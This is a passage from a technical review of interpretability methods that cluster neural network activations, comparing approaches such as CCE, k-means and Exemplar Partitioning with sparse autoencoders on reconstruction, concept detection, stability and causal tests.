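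CCE's vectors were the closest to the labelled means on all three datasets, but this helped predict combinations only on the artificial objects. On the birds and statements, k-means did just as well. Even the labelled means predicted combinations of statement properties poorly, so these activations may not be close to a sum of concept vectors.

Stein and colleagues also measured the error left after rebuilding each activation from the vectors of its true concepts. CCE had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on all three datasets. But on the statements, CCE, k-means and dictionary learning all had lower errors than the labelled means, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the concepts are closer to the true ones.

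The results for single concepts fit the earlier argument about hard clustering. On the artificial objects, CCE's vectors separated each colour perfectly from the others, scoring 1.00 where guessing gives 0.5. K-means had mostly found combinations or shapes. It scored only 0.71 to 0.77 on colours, but 0.87 to 1.00 on combinations such as "green cube". The corresponding table for birds is harder to interpret. Random vectors beat CCE on five of the six concepts, but another method's scores are far below guessing, so the table may contain errors.

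CCE also needs the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each. For the artificial objects, Stein and colleagues chose three concepts per pass, matching the three colours and three shapes in the data. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network wouldn't know these numbers.

They also looked for concepts in larger datasets, where the correct concepts weren't known. In 11,788 bird photographs, CCE found a concept for birds held in someone's hand, which the dataset's labels don't include. Adding its vector to the one for white birds retrieved photographs of white birds in hands. Such examples show that adding concept vectors can work, but not how often it does. In one ImageNet example, where GPT-4o named the concepts, "Dogs" plus "Sleeping in various environments" gave "Sleeping Dogs". In another, "Waterfront Structures and Transportation" plus "Outdoor Activities and Wildlife" gave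 "British Heritage and Infrastructure", which is hard to see as a sum.

As a last test, they trained simple classifiers on the concept scores, the cosines between each activation and each concept vector. The table shows accuracy with the largest number of concepts.

| Dataset | CCE | Best other unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| True or false statements | 87.9% | 87.5% |
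| Skin lesions | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| News topics | 61.7% | 62.2% |

CCE led on three datasets by less than one percentage point, and it did poorly with few concepts. On birds and skin lesions, it also beat classifiers trained on the activations. The concepts can't contain information that the activations lack, so this gain must come from presenting the information in a form that suits the classifier. CCE is also slow, taking about 2.2 hours on the news collection compared with 26 seconds for k-means.

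### Does the silhouette make the difference?

CCE differs from k-means in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the silhouette loss. Stein and colleagues therefore replaced the silhouette loss with a cross-entropy clustering loss and kept the rest of the method the same. The cross-entropy loss rewards activations that let a classifier predict the current cluster labels.

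| | Combinations: silhouette | Combinations: cross-entropy | Similarity: silhouette | Similarity: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Statements | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| Birds | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |

The silhouette loss did better in all six comparisons, but the evidence is strong only for the statements, where the reconstruction error also fell clearly, from 3.94 ± 0.04 to 3.68 ± 0.01. On the objects and birds, the differences in predicting combinations are smaller than the spread of the cross-entropy results.

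Other parts of the method seem to matter at least as much. On the objects, replacing the silhouette loss with cross-entropy lowered the similarity from 0.99 to 0.89, while removing the centroid term lowered it to 0.78. The cross-entropy version's vectors were still closer to the labelled means than k-means vectors were on all three datasets. Much of CCE's advantage therefore probably comes from searching in separate subspaces.

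### Rare and correlated concepts

CCE works less well when a concept is rare. As Stein and colleagues removed more of the red objects from the artificial images, the vector CCE found for red became less like the labelled one.

The silhouette probably contributes to this. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) lists unequal cluster sizes among the conditions that can distort the average score. If 20 of 1,000 images show red objects, those 20 have only 2% of the weight in the average. The clustering step has a similar bias, since k-means can reduce its error more by splitting a large group than by giving a few red objects their own centre.

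*Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) describes a version of the score that averages within each cluster and then across clusters. With three colours, red would count for a third of the score however rare it was. This might help CCE, but it would also give a few unusual images much more influence, and it wouldn't change the bias of k-means.

Correlated attributes are another likely problem. If most red objects are spheres, the vectors for "red" and "sphere" are no longer perpendicular, and removing the colour subspace also removes some information about shape. Some concepts aren't the sum of their parts at all, such as "hot dog", an example Stein and colleagues mention.

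### What the loss does to an ambiguous input

An activation between two clusters has a silhouette score near zero, which can be correct for an ambiguous input. A silhouette loss penalizes that low score even when it is correct.

In the earlier example of five activations at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, the mean silhouette score is 0.62 when the uncertain activation at 5 is in the dog cluster. If training can move that activation, shifting it to 4 raises the mean to 0.72, and shifting it to 0.5 raises it to 0.91. The clusters now look excellent, but the photograph is still just as ambiguous. If the activation had started in the bicycle cluster, training would have moved it toward that cluster instead.

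Soft memberships don't remove this incentive. In the soft silhouette of Vardakas and colleagues, the five activations score 0.586 when the middle one belongs equally to both clusters. Moving the middle activation to 4.5 and changing its memberships to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the score to 0.598. When its memberships are exactly equal, moving toward either cluster is equally good, so the score doesn't push it either way, but any small difference between the memberships tends to grow. Their entropy term strengthens the incentive, although the reconstruction error can counteract it.

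Cluster membership can still vary by degree after training. When Vardakas and colleagues sorted the images in each cluster by membership, the more typical letters and digits came first. But each image had one correct class, so the experiments didn't test what happens to an image with two.

Separate subspaces remove the conflict between attributes, since a red circle can score 1 for both colour and shape. The conflict remains within each attribute because CCE assumes that every input has exactly one concept per attribute. An image of a red cube beside a blue sphere therefore has to count as either red or blue. The test images avoided this problem because each showed only one object.

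CCE can't move the activations, but the projection it learns can hide an input's ambiguity. Suppose many dogs lie at (0, 0), many bicycles at (10, 0), and one ambiguous photograph at (5, 5). Using only the first coordinate puts the photograph halfway between the groups. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first puts the dogs and the photograph at 0 and the bicycles at 10. Adding the coordinates would instead put the photograph with the bicycles. Such projections are easier to find when there are more dimensions. The bird dataset had only 261 images, fewer than the dimensions in CLIP's vectors, so for almost any labelling of the images, some projection could separate them by label.

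The centroid term discourages this kind of tilt, because the direction of a tilted projection no longer matches the line between the cluster means. The results without that term fit this explanation. On the objects, the clusters still separated the combinations well, with prediction of combinations falling only from 1.00 to 0.97. But their vectors pointed in the wrong directions, and similarity to the labelled means fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

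**Ignoring shared clusters** would be a more direct solution. If an activation belongs to both dogs and bicycles, the score could compare its distance to each of them only with its distance to clusters it doesn't belong to. If we add a third cluster at an average distance of 10 from each of the five activations, the activation at 5 scores 0.55 instead of 0, and moving it towards either group doesn't improve its own score. The activation at 1, a clear dog, scores 0.64 as a dog and 0.53 as both, so it correctly keeps only the dog label.

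But this depends on how far away the third cluster is. If it is 30 away, the clear dog scores 0.84 when labelled as both a dog and a bicycle, which is higher than its score as a dog alone. A usable loss would need a penalty for extra labels, or a limit on overlap like the one in NEO-K-Means.

*Model selection strategies for determining the optimal number of overlapping clusters* (Rossbroich, Durieux and Wilderjans, 2022) examines ways to choose the number of clusters when objects can belong to several, including the average silhouette. This use of the silhouette compares finished clusterings, whereas a training loss also shapes the clusters.

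No published method appears to both decide membership in each cluster separately and train with a silhouette loss on an existing network's activations. CCE comes closest, but it allows only one choice per attribute. Liu and Arık assign a trained network's activations to soft clusters, but without a silhouette loss. Doumanoglou and colleagues' detectors can give a patch several labels, but they also learn from other losses. Vardakas and colleagues use a silhouette loss, but they train their own encoder instead of explaining an existing network.

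### What the loss is allowed to change

The damage a silhouette loss can do depends on what training can adjust. The loss is safest when it changes only the cluster assignments. Batool and Hennig, for example, search for the clustering with the highest average silhouette without changing the data. An ambiguous activation may get an arbitrary label, but it stays between the clusters, where a researcher can still find it.

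A loss can also change a projection of frozen activations, as in CCE. The network stays the same, so the concepts still describe it, but the researcher sees only the directions selected by the loss. An orthogonal projection can bring activations closer together but can't move them further apart, so a gap in the projection is also a gap in the original space. A nonlinear encoder, such as the one Liu and Arık train on a network's activations, can stretch a small difference into a wide gap, so researchers should check its clusters against the original distances.

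Finally, the loss can change the network that the researcher wanted to explain. Todescato and Carbonera, for example, add a silhouette term to the training of an image classifier. A cluster in the new network may exist only because of the loss, so it isn't evidence about a network trained without the loss. Gadirov and colleagues also train the representation, but they wanted a useful map of their simulations and had no earlier network to explain.

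Todescato and Carbonera say that their silhouette term "discourages overlapping class distributions". This helps if the overlap comes from poor training, but some overlap reflects real similarity between classes. On photographs of aircraft, the term lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses fell from 48.2% to 43.4%. One would expect this if the loss had weakened the network's lower-ranked guesses. On flowers, however, the same share rose from 47.2% to 54.6%, so the effect isn't general.

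### Training a network to be readable

Changing the network can be fine for someone building a new system, because they don't have to explain an older version of it. If the new network is as accurate as the old one and easier to understand, it may be the better one to use.

Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Interpretability Through Loss-Defined Classification Objective in Structured Latent Spaces*, make a case of this kind. They point to medicine, driving and aviation, where an unreadable model can be hard to certify. Their method, Latent Boost, trains a classifier with

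λ · distance loss + (1 − λ) · cross-entropy,

where the distance loss pulls activations of the same class together and pushes classes apart, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They tested this approach on clothing images and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and offer higher silhouette scores as evidence that the classifier is more interpretable.

That argument is circular, because the loss rewards nearly the same thing that the silhouette measures. The clusters are just the training classes. A fully collapsed classifier would get a perfect silhouette score, even though clustering its last layer would reveal no concepts such as wheels, colours or wings. A better test would be whether people can use the clusters to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

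*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) gives more relevant evidence for training concepts into a network, although it uses a contrastive loss instead of a silhouette loss. The network had to recognise several of 15 shapes at once in artificial images, and the experiment checked whether each discovered concept covered a single shape. K-means performed poorly, which the paper attributes to its concepts not being optimised for the task. This result supports building concepts in during training when the aim is a readable classifier. It is less relevant to explaining an existing classifier, because if that network mixes two shapes together, an accurate description has to mix them too.

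## How does clustering compare with sparse autoencoders?

Clustering puts each activation in a group, while a sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts. Both rebuild activations from a limited set of vectors but differ mainly in how many they can combine.

### One formula for both

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe several ways of finding concepts with a single formula. If the activations are the rows of a table A, each method looks for a set of concept vectors V, called a dictionary, and a table of weights U that make

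‖A − UVᵀ‖²

as small as possible. For a single activation, this means x ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K. The weights form the activation's code, and each method allows different codes:

| Method | Allowed codes |
|---|---|
| K-means | One weight is 1 and the rest are 0 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Any weights that aren't negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only a few non-zero weights, computed by the encoder |
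| PCA | Any weights, positive or negative |

(NMF also requires the concept vectors to have no negative entries, and PCA requires them to be perpendicular.)

The codes matter most for mixed inputs. Suppose again that the vector for dogs is (1, 0), the vector for bicycles is (0, 1), and a photograph of both lies at (1, 1). K-means has to reconstruct the photograph as one or the other, with an error of 1 either way. NMF gives it weights of 1 and 1, which reconstruct it exactly. NMF also gives an ambiguous picture at (0.5, 0.5) weights of one half each, and a picture of neither at (0, 0) weights of zero. NMF and sparse autoencoders can therefore, by design, assign an input to several concepts or to none.

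*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also applies this framework to concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict labelled concepts and then base their answer on them. With non-negative weights, the activations that a dictionary can rebuild exactly form a cone that widens from the origin. K-means can only produce K separate points. Sparse autoencoders fall between the two because only a few features are active at a time. With 16,384 features and two active at a time, an autoencoder has about 134 million possible pairs, while k-means with 16,384 clusters has 16,384 choices.

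But allowing several labels doesn't guarantee that separate properties get separate vectors. Suppose "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for a red circle is their sum. Rebuilding it from the two directions takes a total weight of 1 + 1 = 2. A dedicated "red circle" direction of length one takes only √2, about 1.41. Penalising an autoencoder's total weight therefore favours learning the combination if the dictionary has room for it. This fits Clarke and colleagues' suggestion that larger autoencoders may give combinations their own features, much as k-means does.

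### Rebuilding activations

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, NMF and PCA on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. K-means, which assigns each activation to a single cluster, had a relative reconstruction error of 0.66 to 0.84 (lower is better). NMF and PCA can combine several concepts for each activation. NMF's error was 0.09 lower than that of k-means on every network, and PCA's was another 0.02 to 0.03 lower. Most of the improvement from combining concepts therefore didn't require negative weights, which PCA allows and NMF doesn't.

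NMF's codes are harder to read. With k-means, 95% of the weights were zero, which implies about 20 concepts per class. With NMF, 44–68% were zero, so a typical image had 6 to 11 active concepts. NMF also needs non-negative activations. Many layers of image classifiers produce these, but the layers researchers usually study in language models don't.

Fel and colleagues didn't include a sparse autoencoder in these measurements, but an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model, compared sparse autoencoders with k-means. K-means with 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance in the activations of two layers. Sparse autoencoders with equally large dictionaries often explained more than 90%, but they had many features active at once and may not have been good sparse autoencoders. In a quick replication on GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained 87%, and an autoencoder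 with 32 active features explained about 95%.

So a single label can capture most of the variance even if the activations don't form clusters. If an evenly filled line is cut into five equal pieces, knowing which piece a point is in explains 96% of the variance, although the line has no gaps. The radio receiver's continuous band of noise levels would give a similarly high figure.

If activations were normally distributed and equally spread over all 512 dimensions of Pythia's layers, however, 16,000 k-means clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance in new data. K-means explains more than that in the real activations, so they must be concentrated in some way. They may form distinct clusters, but a few dominant directions could also produce this result.

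### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's clustering method, Exemplar Partitioning, uses fixed representatives in place of the moving centres of k-means. It works as follows:

1. From a sample of activations, the method computes a common centre and the distances between pairs, measured by angle.
2. It sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances. At the 1st percentile, only about 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold.
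3. It then goes through the activations in batches. An activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within the threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new region and becomes its exemplar.
4. The method stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new region.

This procedure is called leader clustering. Rumbelow found that representing each region by a running mean often produced huge regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. A mean may also be unlike any activation the model produces. Fel and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage of k-means that its centroids stay close to real activations. Both views can be right, because a centroid lies among its cluster's members when the cluster is compact but not when it is shaped like a crescent.

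Another advantage of fixed exemplars is that each one comes from a known piece of text, so a researcher can run the same text through another layer or model and see which region it falls into there.

The drawback is that the result depends on the order of the data. For example, if the activations are at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 and the threshold is 6, processing them from left to right produces two regions, with exemplars at 0 and 9. Processing the activation at 5 first produces a single region, because all the others are within 6 of it.

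The number of regions also depends on the kind of text. With the same threshold setting in Gemma-2-2B, chat text produced 58 regions at layer 4 and 89 at layer 20, while code produced 44 and 42 at those layers. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed size, so it can't provide this measurement. Rumbelow cautions that the number of regions may not measure how complex a type of text is.

### Detecting concepts in text

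Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated 72 texts with the concept from 72 texts without it, then tested that region on 72 new texts. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean. The other methods' scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Detector | Mean score (guessing gives 0.5) |
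|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, which trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Directions fitted to the labelled texts | 0.946 |
| Regions, using the mean of their members | 0.937 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.931 |
| Prompted language model | 0.921 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature for the labelled texts | 0.911 |
| Same regions, using their exemplars | 0.832 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature originally linked to the concept | 0.755 |

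This is a good result for clustering, especially because AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of features in a sparse autoencoder. The regions also needed only about 3.6 million tokens of data, compared with 4 billion for the autoencoder, although these figures don't measure total computation.

However, the detector scores a token by its similarity to the chosen region's mean, regardless of which region the token belongs to. The same token can therefore score highly for many concepts. The result shows that cluster means make useful directions, but not that one label per token is enough.

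The means also matter more than the exemplars, the method's distinguishing feature. With exemplars, the same regions scored well below the autoencoder. Rumbelow tried five thresholds with each kind of representative, and 0.937 is the best of the ten results, five of which beat 0.911.

The lead over counting words is only 0.006, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. AxBench may therefore be a weak test of whether a method finds something that only the activations reveal.

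Rumbelow used hard labels to train classifiers that predict properties of a text, such as topic and sentiment, from the share of its tokens in each region. A classifier limited to one region was correct 64.1% of the time. She reports this as 98% of the accuracy of a classifier limited to one coordinate of the activation, which reached 65.2%. But a single coordinate is a weak comparison, since a classifier using the full activation reached 95.9%.

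With all 203 regions, accuracy was 78.6%, which is the 82% of full accuracy mentioned earlier. That share looks high partly because guessing is often right. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the 203 regions retain only 62% of the improvement over guessing, and the finest dictionary, with 20,295 regions, retains about 80%.

Clusters and autoencoder features also don't seem to correspond closely. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region with the 100 that most activated each feature of a sparse autoencoder. About a fifth of the 203 regions had a close match among the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features. The finest dictionary had close matches for only 6.7% of the features. Two methods can represent the same concept but rank different examples highest, so the low match rates don't show that either method misses what the other finds.

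### Detecting objects in photographs

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how to decide whether a concept is present anywhere in an input. A photograph has one activation for each patch, and many patches that show an object score no higher for that concept than background patches do. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the highest-scoring 5–10% of patches that show the concept passed.

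They included k-means and a sparse autoencoder among their sources of concept vectors. K-means grouped the patches into 1,000 clusters. For each labelled concept, they chose the cluster or autoencoder feature that detected it best on a validation set. The table gives the results for CLIP as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for a perfect detector. COCO and Pascal contain everyday scenes, and OpenSurfaces covers materials such as wood and glass.

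| | COCO | Pascal | OpenSurfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, strongest patch | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, strongest patch | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| K-means, average over patches | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sparse autoencoder, average over patches | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Detectors fitted to labels, strongest patch | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

K-means did better than the sparse autoencoder when only the highest patch score counted, but slightly worse when the patch scores were averaged. The choice of scoring made little difference to the autoencoder, perhaps because its training already removes weak responses, as Goldberg and colleagues suggest.

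However, k-means had an unfair advantage. Goldberg and colleagues ran it on six layers of CLIP and used the best layer for each concept. Training autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so they used an existing one that covered only a single late layer. This difference probably accounts for some of k-means's lead of 0.05 to 0.12. The paper also has results for text, but they don't show which method is better, because the clusters came from Llama and Qwen models and the autoencoder features from Gemma.

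As on AxBench, the k-means detectors used graded similarity to a centroid, so a patch could count as evidence for several objects even though k-means had assigned it to one cluster.

### Which groups are easier to recognise?

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, tested whether clusters are more coherent than autoencoder features. It used a million activations from layer 20, centred and scaled to length one. K-means sorted them into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two in each of five rounds, producing 2,048 clusters.

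Even some of the 64 large clusters were easy to name, such as those for adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones. Three of the smaller clusters were for the word "in", one for its use after a verb, one for medical texts and one for the start of a sentence. But the splits didn't always make sense. For example, dividing the verb cluster left forms of "to be" on both sides.

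In the main test, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was a decoy with one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini picked the real set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for features from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing would give 50%.

The comparison is biased towards the clusters, as the experiment's author points out, because it always used the 20 best examples. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its examples were the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 features with only about 39 candidates each, so a feature's examples were the top half of its candidates and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even the smallest clusters had about 5,000 candidates each on average, so their examples were the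 top 0.4%. Using the same percentile for both methods would be fairer.

A cluster also does well on this test if its best examples all mark the same word, because it is then easy to tell from a mixture. Such a cluster may reveal little about what the model has learned. The 97% is good evidence that the clusters' centres are coherent, but weak evidence that clusters are better than autoencoder features.

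### Replacing an activation or changing part of it

The same experiment also tested how changing activations affects Qwen's output. It replaced the activation of the last token in a prompt with a vector pointing towards a cluster's centroid, keeping the original distance from the overall mean, and then let Qwen continue the text.

One prompt ended in "import java", the start of a line of code, which Qwen normally continued with Java's standard libraries. With the centroid of a cluster for "org" in such lines, it continued with libraries whose names begin with "org". Another prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". With the centroid of a cluster for sentence-ending full stops, Qwen began a new sentence.

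In both cases, the model behaved as if the last token had been a typical member of the cluster, so the centroids must be close enough to real activations for later layers to process them normally. But these are only two examples, with no success rate and no comparison with other vectors. Replacing the whole activation also changes a lot at once, so it shows what happens when one word replaces another, but not whether the model uses the property the cluster was named for.

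In principle, a sparse autoencoder lets a researcher remove one concept from an activation by subtracting its feature's contribution, uᵢvᵢ, and leaving the rest unchanged. A cluster's centroid combines everything its members have in common, so moving an activation towards it can change several properties at once.

Rumbelow tested this kind of selective editing with her dictionary of 203 regions, rebuilding each activation from a common centre and a scaled vector for one region. On a benchmark for changing one attribute while preserving others, the region means scored 0.06 for making the intended change and 0.49 for preserving the rest, where 1 is perfect. These scores show a weakness of single regions, but we can't tell from them how much better an autoencoder would do, because 203 regions is a coarse dictionary and she didn't test an autoencoder under the same conditions.

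### Which method suits which task?

Clustering is a good first step with an unfamiliar layer. It needs relatively little data, and hard assignment gives each token a single label to read. Cluster means are good candidates for detecting a known concept when there are some labelled examples for choosing between them. In the experiments on AxBench and on photographs, cluster means did at least as well as autoencoder features, although neither comparison was entirely fair.

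Sparse autoencoders are better suited to activations that combine several properties, especially when some are weak. An autoencoder can give a weak property its own direction, while Rumbelow's regions have to separate every stronger property first. Autoencoders are also the more natural choice for reconstructing activations accurately or editing part of an activation. For image classifiers with non-negative activations, NMF is a simpler way to get several labels per input.

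Supporters of sparse autoencoders can argue that clustering did well at detection only because the researchers gave each token a graded similarity to thousands of centroids, which uses each centroid as a direction rather than as a cluster. But these similarities don't show how much of each concept an activation contains. Distances to two concepts' centroids can't distinguish a photograph of both concepts from a picture of neither, while a sum of concept vectors can. This argument is strong wherever activations really are such sums.

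Supporters of clustering can reply that sparse sums are an assumption of the autoencoder, which produces them whether or not the network does. The red circle example shows that the sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn one combined feature even when the network adds two separate ones. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations more accurately without being better at detecting the concepts people care about. For a researcher who only wants to know whether a text mentions debugging, being able to reconstruct the activation may not justify training an autoencoder on billions of tokens.

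## Are the clusters stable, and does the network use them?

A cluster with coherent members and a clear name can still be poor evidence of what a network has learned. The data alone may produce it. For example, even an untrained network might group every occurrence of "in", because they are all the same word. The cluster may also come from the algorithm, as when k-means cuts the radio receiver's continuous band of noise levels into pieces, or from the random seed or the order of the data. Even when a cluster reflects information the network holds, later layers may not use it. A hair-colour classifier's activations might separate indoor from outdoor photographs although its answers never depend on the difference.

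Researchers can check whether the clusters are stable by repeating the clustering, and whether the network uses them by changing the activations to see if the output changes. They can also cluster an untrained network for comparison.

### Do the same clusters come back?

The regions that Exemplar Partitioning finds depend on the order of the data. To measure the effect, Rumbelow built dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five orders, at each of three distance thresholds. She paired regions across runs to match their means as closely as possible, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair.

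She also looked for a way to predict from a single run which regions will recur. Suppose a region has n members, each scaled to length one. Let c be the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. Her statistic is

D = log₁₀(n c²).

A region with 1,000 members has a D of 2.9 when c = 0.9 and about 2 when c = 0.3. The rank correlation between D and the matched similarity was about 0.68. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 in the fifth of regions with the highest D, and 0.59 to 0.62 in the fifth with the lowest.

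A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and 0.6 to 53 degrees, so even the most reliable regions reappear only approximately from one run to the next. A match of 0.6 means little if neighbouring regions within one dictionary are typically that similar to each other. The comparison also covers only the regions' means. Their borders still move between runs, so a word near a border can change region.

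Rumbelow suggests setting aside regions with a low D before interpreting them. She expects tight regions to be stable, because whichever member arrives first is close to all the others. In large, evenly filled areas, the instability may be impossible to remove, because no border position is better than another.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Rumbelow cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. She considers it an advantage of her method that D estimates each region's instability without a second run.

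Some algorithms have no random seed. Agglomerative clustering, for example, always produces the same tree from the same activations, but another sample of text could still produce a different tree.

### Small changes to the input

If clusters are useful, an image should also stay in the same cluster after small changes. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) ran k-means separately on several layers of a network and described each image by its cluster in each layer, such as 2→1→2→4. One of their networks classified celebrity photographs as bald or as one of four hair colours. They altered the photographs and counted how many cluster assignments stayed the same.

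| Change to the photograph | Assignments unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.10 | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Rotation by up to 10° | 92% | 96% |
| The same rotation, with shifts of up to 5% and scaling of up to 10% | 77% | 90% |

The accuracy figures probably show how often the network kept its original answer. They start at 100% for unaltered photographs, even though the network was right on only about 87% of its test set.

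Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the activations drift before the answers change, so paths could give an early warning that a network is fragile. But hard assignment may account for part of the difference, because an activation near a border can change cluster after moving too little to affect later layers.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether readable features require a trained network. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. For the first, they replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The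 third was the model before training began.

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features from examples. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models.

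As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token in a trained model's input a new random vector each time it occurred. The scores dropped to near chance, which suggests that the readable features in the random networks come from each token having the same vector every time. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing about days.

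Features in later layers did respond to a wider range of tokens in the trained networks, but in the random networks features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

Heap and colleagues tested only autoencoders, but their result is a reason to be cautious about clusters too. A cluster that contains only one word is weak evidence of learning, since a random network could produce it. A cluster that groups many words with the same role, like Elman's verbs, is stronger evidence, but some of the words' similarity can come from the words that precede them. Running the same clustering on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the similarity remains.

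### What training changes in image clusters

*Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) includes an untrained network in its experiments on images. Its method, NAVE, clusters the activations at different positions in an image, so each cluster covers a region of the image. NAVE can combine several layers by enlarging their grids to the same size and joining the scaled activations at each position.

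They tested whether these regions match objects. They used k-means on only the last block of a vision transformer to divide each image into five clusters, then compared the regions with boxes people had drawn around objects. A region counted as correct if the overlap between its box and an object's box was more than half of the total area the two covered. The table gives the percentage of successes on three photo collections. The network is ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, unless stated otherwise.

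| Network | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.2 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet's labels | 68.7 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| Trained with DINO, without labels | 62.7 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Trained on STL-10, a small photograph collection | 44.2 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| Trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Larger transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet's labels | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
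| No network, segments based on colour | 43.1 | 46.0 | 38.5 |

Training on ImageNet added 16 to 24 percentage points to the untrained network's score. Without that comparison, all of the 68.7% might have looked like evidence of learned concepts. The untrained network scored high partly because the test used the true box to pick the best of the five regions. Segments based on colour did nearly as well as the untrained network on two of the three collections.

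The larger transformer was trained on the same images as the small one but scored no better than the untrained network, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that it may have learned misleading cues, or divided objects into smaller parts that NAVE did not recombine. In the second case, the network could represent objects well and still score low, because the five clusters would not match whole objects.

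They also used NAVE to look for shortcuts. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and, for some of them, added a small black box to every healthy image. When they added the box without otherwise varying the training images, the clusters picked out the box and hardly any organs. The paper illustrates this with two X-rays, which shows that NAVE can reveal a shortcut but not how reliably it does so.

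### Predicting the answer from the clusters

If the clusters contain the information a network uses to decide, its decision should be predictable from them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this on the hair-colour network by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the network's answer from an image's path alone.

| Information given to the random forest | Answers predicted correctly |
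|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final one | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final one | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final one | about 90% |

The last three rows are less impressive than they look because they divide the final layer more finely, and that layer produces the class scores. A finer division gives the forest a more exact record of the answer it has to predict. The 78% from the earlier layers is better evidence that the clusters capture something relevant, but the forest could reach it with information that the network doesn't use. If blond people more often stood in front of pale walls, clusters for wall colour would help predict "blond" even if the network based its answer only on hair. The same objection applies to the surrogate classifier that Liu and Arık built from soft clusters.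 Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations, without causal guarantees.

In a second experiment, the researchers added coloured patches to the training images so that they would know what the network relied on. They put a red patch on 90% of the cat photographs and a blue patch on 90% of the dog photographs, then trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the same pattern and 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned to use the patches.

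In line with this, one path contained 4,578 images, all but two with a blue patch, and another contained 4,572, all but five with a red one. A third path held 847 images with mixed colours and about as many cats as dogs. The average share of a path's images that belonged to its most common class fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the patch colours became random. This drop adds little information because it is almost the same as the drop in accuracy.

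Someone could easily have discovered the shortcut by looking at images from the first two paths, but changing the patches proved that the network used it.

### Removing a concept from an activation

Researchers can also subtract the part of an activation that points along a concept's vector, as Yu and colleagues did. If the concept matters, this should change the result more than removing an unrelated direction does.

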